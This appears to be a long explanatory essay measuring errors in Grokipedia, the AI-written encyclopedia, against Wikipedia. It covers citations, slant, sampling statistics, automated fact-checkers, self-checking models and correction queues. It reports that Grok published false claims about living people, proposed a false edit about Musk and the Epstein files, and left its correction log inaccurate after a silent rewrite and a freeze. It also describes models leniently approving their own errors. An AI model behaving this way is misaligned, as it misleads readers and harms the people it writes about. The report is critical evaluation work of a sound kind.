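(The Wikipedia figures for controversial articles come from Mantzarlis's earlier summary, which DiResta quotes.)

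To address the objection that Wikipedia's editors are judging a competitor by their own standards, Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Grokipedia again cited good sources less often, with 21.3% of its citations going to sites with good scores, compared with 27.4% of Wikipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite, so the quality of the rest is unknown.

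The figures for whole articles also exaggerate the difference in judgement, because Grokipedia has about twice as many citations, which gives each entry more chances to include a bad one. The share of citations that go to "generally unreliable" sites is a fairer comparison, and by that measure Grokipedia's rate is a little less than double.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia has 1,050 citations to conversations that people had with the Grok chatbot and shared online, a kind of source specific to AI-written works. The entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one in which a user asks for "some dirt" on him. The chatbot's reply ended with a warning that some of the dirt was solid and some speculative. Grokipedia cites the conversation only for a mild sentence about a food contamination scandal, so little harm came of it. But citing such conversations could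 put a chatbot's speculation about a living person into an encyclopedia, with a footnote that makes it look checked.

Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, looked at fewer entries but compared the writing more closely. They started with English Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia in November 2025. They combined eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style into one score, which split the pairs into two distinct groups. About 34% of the Grokipedia articles were close to Wikipedia's, and 66% diverged markedly.

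An entry that corrects Wikipedia's mistakes also diverges from it, so divergence alone doesn't show that an entry is wrong. The rewritten entries could be more or less accurate than Wikipedia's, but they are harder to read. On a scale of American school grades, their prose scores 16.9, about the level of a university graduate, while Wikipedia's scores 10.9, about the level of a 16-year-old.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, while Mohammadi and Yasseri found 20 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35 on Wikipedia. Both can be true of the same entry. If Grok expands a 400-word Wikipedia article with 14 references to 1,400 words and 28 references, the number of references doubles, but the number per 1,000 words falls from 35 to 20.

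The choice of entries also matters. Triedman and Mantzarlis covered nearly all of Grokipedia, including many subjects on which Wikipedia's article is short and Grok had plenty to add. The most-edited Wikipedia articles are already long, and in Mohammadi and Yasseri's sample, Grokipedia's versions were only 22% longer. That extra length doesn't make up for having fewer references per word. Multiplying their averages for length and reference density gives roughly 150 references per entry on Grokipedia and 220 on Wikipedia.

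*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) confirms this with a direct count. Its October 2026 revision compares 1,000 of the most-revised articles as they stood that September. Grokipedia averaged 258 citations per entry and Wikipedia 337. So Grokipedia has fewer references on famous subjects by either measure, and its larger total comes from less famous ones.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues also sorted the citations by type. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, while posts, personal blogs and similar material were 4.9 times as common on Grokipedia. The gap in academic citations was widest in history and society, where they made up 36% of citations in the average Wikipedia article and 14% in the average Grokipedia article. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among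 Wikipedia's, but their count misses the many scholarly books that Wikipedia's editors cite through Google Books or without a link. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books themselves, which is probably the better method.

### Bad sources, slant and false statements

False statements don't always come from bad websites. The false story about Savage and the *National Review* cited a genuine article by the other party to the dispute, but Grok reversed what happened. The false claim about DiResta's team had earlier appeared in congressional records. Counting citations to blacklisted websites would not detect either error.

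Koch and Posztos found that Grokipedia exaggerates the ideological differences between American politicians. This could be so even if every sentence in the politicians' biographies were true, because a writer can slant an entry by choosing which true facts to put first. The Journal gives an example from the entry on George Floyd, whose murder by a police officer in 2020 set off worldwide protests. The opening sentence describes him as a man with a long criminal record. Such an opening can damage a reputation without saying anything false, so slant belongs in an account of harm, but a study of slant can't supply an error rate.

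The evidence on slant is also more mixed than the evidence on sources. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles on members of governments. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. The study also found bias in Wikipedia, which tended to favour socially liberal politicians, while Grokipedia favoured those on the economic right. Sanger got the opposite result when he asked ChatGPT to rate the introductions of 11 pairs of articles from 1 (most neutral) to 5 (most biased). Grokipedia averaged 2.1 and Wikipedia 3.5. Sanger had originally picked those topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias and says the exercise isn't a scientific study, so the larger comparison deserves much more weight.

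Sanger's ratings show how neutrality can conflict with accuracy. ChatGPT gave Wikipedia's introduction to alternative medicine the worst possible score, partly for using words such as "pseudoscience" and "lack biological plausibility". Sanger had instructed it to count an article as biased if it took a side on any question that is widely or prominently debated. By that standard, an entry that treated the cause of AIDS as an open question could score better for neutrality than one that said HIV causes it. A better neutrality score for a medical entry may therefore be a sign that the entry is less accurate.

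### From single cases to error rates

The cases show that Grokipedia has published serious errors about living people and medicine, but they are weak evidence of how many there are. Grokipedia has six million entries, so a serious error in one entry out of 10,000 would mean 600 entries with serious errors, and one in 100 would mean 60,000. Either rate would be enough to produce the dozen or so cases that people have written about.

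Adair, Savage and Sanger would presumably have looked themselves up whatever their entries contained, so their entries are somewhat better evidence than ones that became news for being outrageous. Sanger thought most of the errors in his were minor, and Savage found the plain facts in his accurate. But people who find a dull, correct entry about themselves rarely publish an essay about it. All three are also public figures in American media or politics, so their entries probably attract more dispute than a footballer's or a chemist's.

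Checkers make mistakes too. Tuquero's review originally listed as an error the statement in Grokipedia's entry on the Nobel Prize in Physics that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the ceremony. PolitiFact had confused the order of the ceremony with the order in which the committees announce the winners, which starts with medicine. Caulfield checked the claim with an AI fact-checking tool, then confirmed from a recording of the ceremony that Grokipedia was right. PolitiFact corrected its article in December 2025. This is only one mistake in a longer review, but it is a reason to prefer cases in which the checker names the evidence, as Savage does at length.

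It is also hard to separate Grokipedia's own problems from those of AI writing in general. Its use of unreliable websites is probably a choice by xAI, since another publisher could block them. If Savage is right about the instructions, the strained search for controversies is probably xAI's choice too. LLMpedia's lower rate of false claims on famous subjects is some evidence that a different design gives different results. Merging two people who share a name is more likely to be a general problem, because other companies' models have done it in controlled tests. Citing sources that don't support the text is also more likely to be general, because WikiCrow did it too. The harshest criticism of Grokipedia is therefore mostly about the problems that another publisher could most easily avoid.

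No study appears to have drawn high-stakes entries at random from both an AI-written encyclopedia and a human-written one and graded the errors by severity. The 1,614 biographies of politicians that Koch and Posztos compared could be used for such a study, since they come in matched pairs. Graders who didn't know which encyclopedia each claim came from could check a random few hundred of them and rate how badly each error would hurt its subject. But politicians are among the best-documented people alive, so even a good result would be weak evidence that entries on private citizens with common names are accurate.

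## How rare errors are found

Suppose experts check 300 entries drawn at random from an encyclopedia of six million and find no serious errors. If 1% of all entries had a serious error, each entry drawn would have a 99% chance of being clean, and all 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A higher rate would make that result even less likely. The experts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

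By the rule of three, if *n* checks are all clean, meaning they find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact formula, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*), for the number of clean checks needed to show that a rate is below *r*, which is 299 for a rate of 1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. For 90% confidence, *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 2.303/*n*, so about 230 clean checks would be enough for the 1% limit.

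One percent of six million is 60,000, so up to 60,000 entries could have serious errors even though the sample had none. The real number could be far lower, but clean samples are common even when many entries have serious errors. If one entry in 1,000 has a serious error, 300 random checks will miss all 6,000 of those entries 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks, or 15 years' work for one expert at an hour per check.

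The calculation also assumes that the experts catch every error. If they notice only 80% of serious errors, 300 checks that find none put the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%. Engineers use the same method, called zero-failure testing, to certify mechanical and electrical devices. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may already have tuned a system to pass. An encyclopedia's publisher could likewise improve the entries it expects experts to check, so it is better if someone else draws the sample after the text is final.

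### Checking high-stakes entries more often

Suppose 60,000 of the six million entries, or 1%, are high-stakes. A random sample of 30,000 would include only about 300 of them. An expert who mainly cares about drug doses and criminal accusations could instead draw 300 entries directly from the high-stakes list, which would take a hundredth of the work. If none of them has an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 600 high-stakes entries with errors, which is 1% of the high-stakes entries and 1 in 10,000 of the whole encyclopedia.

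That is a limit for the whole encyclopedia only if ordinary entries contain no serious errors, and some probably do, such as a village article that names the wrong resident as a murderer. So it is worth checking some ordinary entries too, then weighting the results to undo the uneven sampling. Here is an invented example:

| | High-stakes entries | Ordinary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the encyclopedia | 60,000 | 5,940,000 |
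| Entries checked | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Checked entries with a serious error | 30 | 1 |
| Entries that each check stands for | 40 | 3,960 |
| Estimated entries with a serious error | 1,200 | 3,960 |

The estimates add up to 5,160 entries, or 0.09% of the encyclopedia. Without the weights, 31 bad entries in 3,000 checks would suggest a rate of 1%, about twelve times too high. The estimate for high-stakes entries is fairly precise, with a plausible range of 800 to 1,700. The estimate for ordinary entries depends on a single error and could easily be anywhere from 100 to 22,000. Weighted sampling can therefore measure errors with relatively few checks in the entries where they do the most harm, but it can't show with so few checks that the other 99% are free of serious errors.

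Early results can also help testers decide where to look next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried this on arithmetic word problems generated from templates with variable names and numbers. Failures were concentrated on a few values. On one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method starts with random versions of a problem, notes which values appear in the failures and draws those values more often in the next round. It then gives each result less weight the more it has oversampled that kind of problem, and it includes some purely random draws so that it never ignores any region completely.

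In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer model answers than plain random sampling for the same precision. For another model and template, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer. Encyclopedias are harder to test this way because their entries, unlike arithmetic problems, don't come with an answer key. But shared names, scarce sources and recently changed facts are known causes of error, so entries with those features would be a sensible place to start.

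### Splitting, searching and judging

Automatic checking can cover far more entries than experts can. Usually, as in LLMpedia's evaluation, a language model splits the entry into claims that make sense on their own, so that "He studied there" becomes "Vannevar Bush studied at Tufts University". Software then looks for evidence in other sources, and a model judges each claim against it.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced this method for biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. They split sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported facts. Having people check one biography cost $4, so they also built an automatic version. They report an error rate below 2% for it, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so wrong verdicts can cancel out. A checker that passes ten false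 claims and fails ten true ones gets the overall score exactly right. It can therefore measure average accuracy well and still miss the false claims.

SAFE, a 2024 system, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) objected that both earlier systems treat every claim as something that evidence could prove true or false. VeriScore skips opinions and other statements that nobody could check, but it is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a 14-sentence text yields about 23 claims and takes some 60 model calls and searches, or about 100 seconds. Checking six million such texts one after another would take about 19 years, though a publisher could run many checks at once.

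VeriScore searches the web for each claim, while LLMpedia's checker searches only for the subject's name. Searching for the claim finds more specific pages but can find pages that repeat the mistake, including copies of the entry itself. Searching by name avoids some of these pages but is more likely to miss the specialised page that would settle the matter. Saeed and Razniewski also limit web evidence mainly to a list of 133 rated sites. Their judge sometimes refutes a claim only because the evidence doesn't address it, which goes against its instructions. Their software overrode 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts for this reason.

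To test the judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1-nano, one person reviewed 99 of its verdicts alongside the Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The person agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "unverifiable" ones. In a smaller test with web evidence, the person agreed with only seven of ten "refuted" verdicts. Seeing the judge's answer first may have made agreement more likely. The published totals are also inconsistent, because they show the person classing only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted despite agreeing with 27 "refuted" verdicts.

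The four disputed "supported" verdicts matter most for finding rare errors. In a random sample of LLMpedia entries, the judge marked about 68% of claims as supported and 1.2% as refuted. If even one of the four disputed claims was false, it would suggest that about 2% of all claims are errors the judge marked as supported, more than the 1.2% it caught. A sample of 33 is far too small to settle this.

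### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a checker examines 100,000 claims, of which 1% are false. It catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged claims are real errors, because true claims outnumber false ones 99 to 1 and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Catching 99% of errors would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting false alarms to 1% of true claims would raise it to 48%.

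Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The checker gives the right verdict on 95% of claims, but a program that called every claim true would be right 99% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (2026) counts a checker as useful only if it beats such a program, which means scoring above 90% when 10% of claims are false. That standard is too strict for an encyclopedia, where missing a wrong dose does more harm than a false alarm. Although 85% of the claims it flags are true, the checker cuts the number a person must read from 100,000 to 5,850, and only about one in 940 of the claims it passes is false. A publisher shouldn't delete every flagged claim, because that would remove more than five true statements for each false one.

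Real checkers can do worse than this. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes AI agents that write scientific papers, along with software that checks the numbers in those papers. In papers that people had already audited, the first version of one checker flagged the single wrong number but also 157 of 528 correct ones. Most of the false alarms were numbers missing from its answer key. Sending those numbers to a person instead of calling them wrong, and re-reading tables the checker had skipped, cut the false alarms to 47. The checker still flagged the real error.

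They also tested other checkers by planting errors in a finished paper, which is an easy way to estimate how many errors a checker misses. The checkers found all five miscitations and all six exaggerated claims in each of three trials. But when people audited five papers for natural errors, they found five exaggerated claims, and the same claim checker caught only three of them. Planted errors may be easier to spot. A publisher could still plant wrong doses in copies of drug entries, and a checker that missed those would not be good enough.

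### Two audits of the checkers

In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures, and the author rechecked it. İlter withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

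None of the 939 citations that the first audit flagged was a fabrication. At least 652 were real works, and 208 matched no reference at all and were probably scraps of tables and captions. When the software read PDF files, it often lost the space after a reference's identifier, so it looked up the identifier with the next words attached and found nothing. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. With fabrications this rare, even a checker that caught every one and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine references would raise about seven false alarms for each fabrication it caught.

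The improved software wasn't reliable either. On its first pass, it flagged only five of the 13 fabrications. Nine of the 13 combined a real paper's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine also had the real paper's correct identifier. İlter had to read the entries to find them. No second person checked the verdicts, so the count could be slightly off, but the 17% figure was clearly wrong.

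Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers. A random sample of 300 references would have contained none of them 65% of the time, but anyone who found one would have had good reason to check the rest of that paper's references.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied a checker that worked much better. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from four European guidelines. The researchers did this three times with each of four search methods, then re-examined all 606 "refuted" verdicts by hand.

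| What the re-examination found | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Of the claims the checker refuted, 47% were real errors, so trusting it would have about doubled the error count. Many of these verdicts concern the same claim in different runs. When each claim is counted once, 59 of 160 were real errors.

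To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, Masimov and colleagues used weighted sampling. A second model reviewed 300 claims that the checker had accepted and disputed 11. A doctor then judged all 11, plus 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, as were two of the 89. The raw error rate is 5%, but disputed claims are over-represented among the 100 the doctor judged, and correcting for this gives 3.2%. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, this suggests about 450 missed errors, more than the 284 that the checker caught. The estimate is rough, with a range of 95 to 963.

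All five missed errors were close to correct, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. This is worrying for drug entries, where a slightly wrong number can look normal.

Repeating the check seems to find more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run apparently started from a newly written answer, so a run may have missed some errors because its answer didn't contain them. The gain for a fixed encyclopedia entry could therefore be smaller. Repetition is cheap, since writing, checking and correcting one answer cost less than two cents.

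### Models that check their own writing

A model that checks its own work from memory relies on the same knowledge that produced the error. If it learned a wrong birth year that several websites had copied, it will probably approve the same year when it checks.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. To see whether the models were equally lenient with any wrong answer, Jin and colleagues also gave each one wrong answers from the other five, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, a checker's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At the lower figure, a model that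 accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own.

Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Asking a narrower question worked better: Jin and colleagues had the model work out what visible detail would separate two possible answers, then look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. For a drug entry, the equivalent would be to ask for the maximum dose in the official leaflet without showing the entry's figure, then compare the two numbers.

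These were small models looking at images, and they did considerably better on everyday images than on medical ones, so the 71% figure doesn't apply to text. Self-checking is also more useful when the model has documents to read. In the cardiology study, the second model was GPT-5.4, which had also written the answers. Given the guideline passages, it confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors. But it also agreed with 113 of the smaller model's 235 mistaken refutations, so a person is still needed even with better evidence.

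### Whether a second model helps

Some direct evidence suggests that a different model can detect errors that the writing model can't. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable each word of the answer was according to a second model. If the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, the second may assign "1942" a low probability. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones, this signal scored 0.73 on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal for some pairs of models. All the models tested were small.

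The danger is that both models accept the same false claim, so that nobody looks at it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which this happens:

shared misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving the share each model accepts reduces it to 2.0%. So an accurate second checker is usually a better choice than one that just makes different mistakes.

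The correlations in this example are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for same-family and different-family pairs of models when they read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. On average, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims if the models were from the same family and 8.9% if they were from different families. A second way of reading the verdicts reversed the order, with 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

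Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In a study of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that models from different companies share confident errors more often than chance would explain.

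Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. This test probably overstates the problem for dates and doses, because Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

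Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In the cardiology study, 27% of the accepted claims that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the rest. The 27% figure is based on only 11 claims, and the true rate could be as low as 10%, but even then, checking disputed claims would be a much better use of a doctor's time than checking random ones.

Checking whether a model contradicts itself can also reveal errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the test can find errors without an answer key. It can't detect the errors of a model that consistently gets both wrong.

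### Readers, and entries that nobody reads

Readers sometimes find errors that software would miss. A reader's question led to the withdrawal of the 17% figure, and people reading entries about themselves found many of the best-documented mistakes in Grokipedia. Readers cost the publisher nothing, but they find errors only on the pages they open.

If one reading in 10,000 leads someone to notice and report a particular error, an entry with 30,000 readings every four weeks gets its first report after about nine days on average. With 300 readings, it takes about two and a half years, and with ten readings, 77 years. Most of the Wikipedia articles that anyone opens get fewer than 300 readings in four weeks, and an AI-written encyclopedia with millions of obscure entries probably has an even larger share of such pages.

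In all three cases, an error is read an average of 10,000 times before anyone reports it. So an error in an obscure entry lasts longer but doesn't necessarily mislead more people. This is less reassuring for entries about living people, because someone can lose a job after a single employer reads the error.

The chance that a reader notices an error also depends on the kind of error. Someone who looks up a drug's maximum dose usually doesn't know it, so a wrong figure may go unreported even on a popular page. A fan will probably notice a wrong birthplace in a footballer's biography within days. Reader reports are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most dangerous.

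Random samples and automatic checks can cover entries that nobody reads. But these entries tend to have the fewest documents to check against, so an automatic checker will often return "unverifiable". If an entry is about a private person with a common name and little written about them, that person may be the only one able to recognise a mistake, and they may not know the entry exists.

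## How errors are corrected, and how long they last

An error's exposure is the number of times people read it before someone corrects it:

exposure = readers per day × days until correction

On an entry with 1,000 readers a day, an error that lasts three minutes is read about twice, and one that lasts 150 days is read 150,000 times. In Grokipedia's first months, Grok usually accepted or rejected suggested corrections within minutes, but in 2026 about five months passed without a decision on any.

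The count starts when the error appears, which can be long before anyone reports it. If one reading in 10,000 leads to a report, as in the earlier example, people will read the error about 10,000 times before someone reports it, and they will keep reading it until it is fixed.

| Average number of readings | 1,000 readers a day | 10 readers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first report | 10,000 | 10,000 |
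| Added by a three-minute wait | 2 | almost none |
| Added by a two-week wait | 14,000 | 140 |
| Added by a 150-day wait | 150,000 | 1,500 |

Quick decisions therefore matter most on popular pages. On obscure pages, most of an error's exposure comes before anybody notices it, so better checking would help more than faster decisions.

Readers are also hard to count. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's counter had recorded over 83 million views of Barack Obama's entry since October 2025. The traffic analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the whole site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, or about 80 million a year at that rate. Software therefore probably accounted for most of the views of Obama's entry. Programs that read an error can spread it, but a publisher that wants to know how many people an error has misled needs to count human readers separately.

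### How Wikipedia corrects errors

A reader who spots a mistake on Wikipedia can usually click "edit", change the sentence and see the correction online within seconds. Nobody has to approve it first. The main exceptions are pages that attract a lot of vandalism, such as the article on Donald Trump, which only the most experienced editors can change.

If an edit makes an article worse, another editor can restore the previous version in a click or two, because the software keeps every version. Many editors use watchlists to see recent changes to pages they care about, and bots undo the crudest vandalism. Anyone can sort the editing logs by page, user or IP address, as techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess* points out. Somebody who finds one invented claim can look through everything else the same account has written. Editors who keep reversing each other should take the argument to the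 talk page, and administrators can lock the page or block accounts if they don't.

Wikipedia editors must immediately delete any damaging claim about a living person that has no good source, without discussing it first. The usual limit of three reversals a day doesn't apply to these deletions. Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, but they can remove an unsourced libel, raise the problem on a public noticeboard or email a team of volunteers. Some true statements will disappear for a while under the deletion rule, which is reasonable when the alternative is leaving a false accusation up while editors argue.

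### Planted errors and hoaxes

Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave reported in 2004 that when someone deleted most of a Wikipedia article, the median time to repair was 2.8 minutes. The mean was about a week, because a few deletions lasted far longer. A mostly missing article is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

The results for planted false statements are less reassuring. In 2004 the communication researcher Alexander Halavais added 13 errors to various articles, and editors removed all of them within hours. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objected that an editor who caught one error could have found the rest by checking Halavais's other edits. Magnus planted 36 false claims in articles about philosophers in a way that made them harder to connect. Editors removed between a third and a half within 48 hours, after which Magnus removed the rest.

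Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, left his errors in place for longer. In 2015 he reported that about half of the false claims he had put into 31 articles were still there after more than two months. One absurd claim that remained, in the article on inflammation, was that volcanic rock produced by the body causes the pain. Kohs estimated that more than 100,000 people had viewed the page in that time. Thirty-one articles are too few to give a good estimate of how often errors last this long. All three experiments are also old, and Wikipedia's tools for catching bad edits have improved.

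In 2007 Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues at the University of Minnesota measured damage by its exposure, meaning the number of times people viewed it. Editors repaired 42% of damage almost immediately, before it was likely to mislead anyone, but about 11% of cases lasted for more than 100 views. The researchers looked for damage only among edits that someone later reversed. Their data therefore omit plausible false claims that nobody noticed, so these figures understate the problem.

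The same limitation applies to the largest study of hoaxes. In 2016 Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec examined over 20,000 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes. Editors caught about 90% of them within an hour of volunteers' first check of the new page, but about 1% lasted more than a year. That 1% could account for most of the times hoaxes were read. If each hoax were read ten times a day, 90 hoaxes that each lasted an hour would be read fewer than 40 times in total, while one that lasted a year would be read 3,650 times.

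Some errors lasted much longer. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war in 17th-century India, stayed up for more than five years and earned "Good Article" status from a volunteer reviewer who didn't discover that its sources were fake. An article on Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Aboriginal Australian god, lasted almost ten years. Few people look up either subject. A more harmful error was in the article on the Nazi concentration camp in Warsaw. For about 15 years, it presented as fact a discredited story that the camp had gas chambers and that some 200,000 people, mostly Poles, died there. The camp was real, which probably made the false claims harder to spot.

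### Grokipedia's queue

Readers who suggest a change to Grokipedia first highlight the passage they want to correct. The suggestion is then "in review" until Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected", and an approved one should become "implemented" when the text changes. Human editors do not regularly take part in this process.

Grokipedia's suggestion system produced very few changes in its first weeks. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on Trump about three weeks after Grokipedia opened. Wikipedia's article had changed 185 times since the launch, while Grokipedia's had one approved change and six other suggestions that Grok had rejected or not yet decided on. Many of Wikipedia's changes were presumably small or reversed earlier ones, so these counts measure activity better than accuracy.

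Decisions soon came faster. The median suggestion in the first few months got a decision in roughly three minutes, according to data that DiResta and Robertson cite from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The center had collected the edits from a live feed on the site. Its analysis, CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok had come to make more than three quarters of the suggestions. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

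These rates are mildly reassuring, because models that check their own answers tend to be too lenient, and Grok at least didn't favour its own suggestions over people's. It also rejected some trivia. After the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her entry, then rejected the idea as a minor personal conflict. But acceptance rates don't show whether Grok accepted the right suggestions. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although they had done so several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok approved the change.

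DiResta and Robertson's larger sample has a similar weakness. They found that before the freeze Grok approved or implemented 76.5% of factual edits, and that 97% of all suggestions were labeled as updated information. They conclude that the queue wasn't full of junk. But the label only describes the type of change, so a vandal's false date could presumably get it too. The Tow Center's logs contain spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries alongside real corrections. A three-minute decision shortens the life of an error if the decision is right, but a wrong approval adds a false claim to an entry just as quickly.

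Corrections can also take much longer than decisions on suggested edits. In *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta recalls that users used to learn within three to five minutes whether Grok would accept an edit. But in the site's early days, Grok took about two weeks to fix false claims about her team after she reported them.

### The rewrite and the freeze

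On 14 March 2026 Grok appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia at once, which damaged the record of earlier corrections. Each suggestion was tied to the passage the reader had highlighted. When those passages changed, the software could no longer find them, and it relabelled many approved suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from Grokipedia's first week. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the entry seems to include the requested changes. In the cases DiResta and Robertson describe, the rewrite made the log inaccurate but left the corrections in place. They reviewed only several cases, too few to rule out that old errors came back. If they calculated the 76.5% approval rate from the altered log, the original rate was probably higher.

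Grok stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April. It approved 12 edits to the entry for ChatGPT that day, and every later suggestion there stayed "in review". Its own suggestions had already tailed off between March and mid-April, and it had apparently stopped implementing approved suggestions from readers in late March. To test whether the stoppage was limited to sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson suggested adding an uncontroversial, easily checked fact to the entry on SpaceX, that the company had sold shares to the public in June. Grok did not act on the suggestion, and other people's requests to add the same fact had been waiting since the day after the sale.

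They also considered whether only the queue had broken while Grok kept editing in the background. About 480 pages had archived copies from both before and after 24 April, and the body text hadn't changed on any of them. By the rule of three, it is unlikely that more than about 0.6% of such pages changed. Archives tend to save popular pages, but those are the ones there would have been most reason to update.

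By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Readers had submitted an average of 216 a week after April, only about 3,200 in total. If both figures cover the same pages, nearly 10,000 of the waiting suggestions dated from before the freeze, about 4% of the 225,496 in the sample. Either reviews had slowed before they stopped, or Grok had always left a small share of suggestions undecided. The median wait can be short even when a few people wait a long time, as the early studies of Wikipedia found.

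xAI didn't announce the freeze. DiResta told Klonick and colleagues that she considered this silence the bigger problem, because readers and other software continued to treat the site as up to date. A notice on each page with the date of the last update would have cost almost nothing. The live feed of edits had also stopped working some time between mid-January and early March, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether editing had stopped or only the record of it.

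Updates resumed in September. IT之家 reports that the site is accepting edits again, and outsiders can again see some of Grok's changes on its live edits page. It is unclear whether Grok worked through the old suggestions or restored the labels it had wrongly changed, or whether there is any new safeguard against updates stopping again without notice.

### One model or many editors

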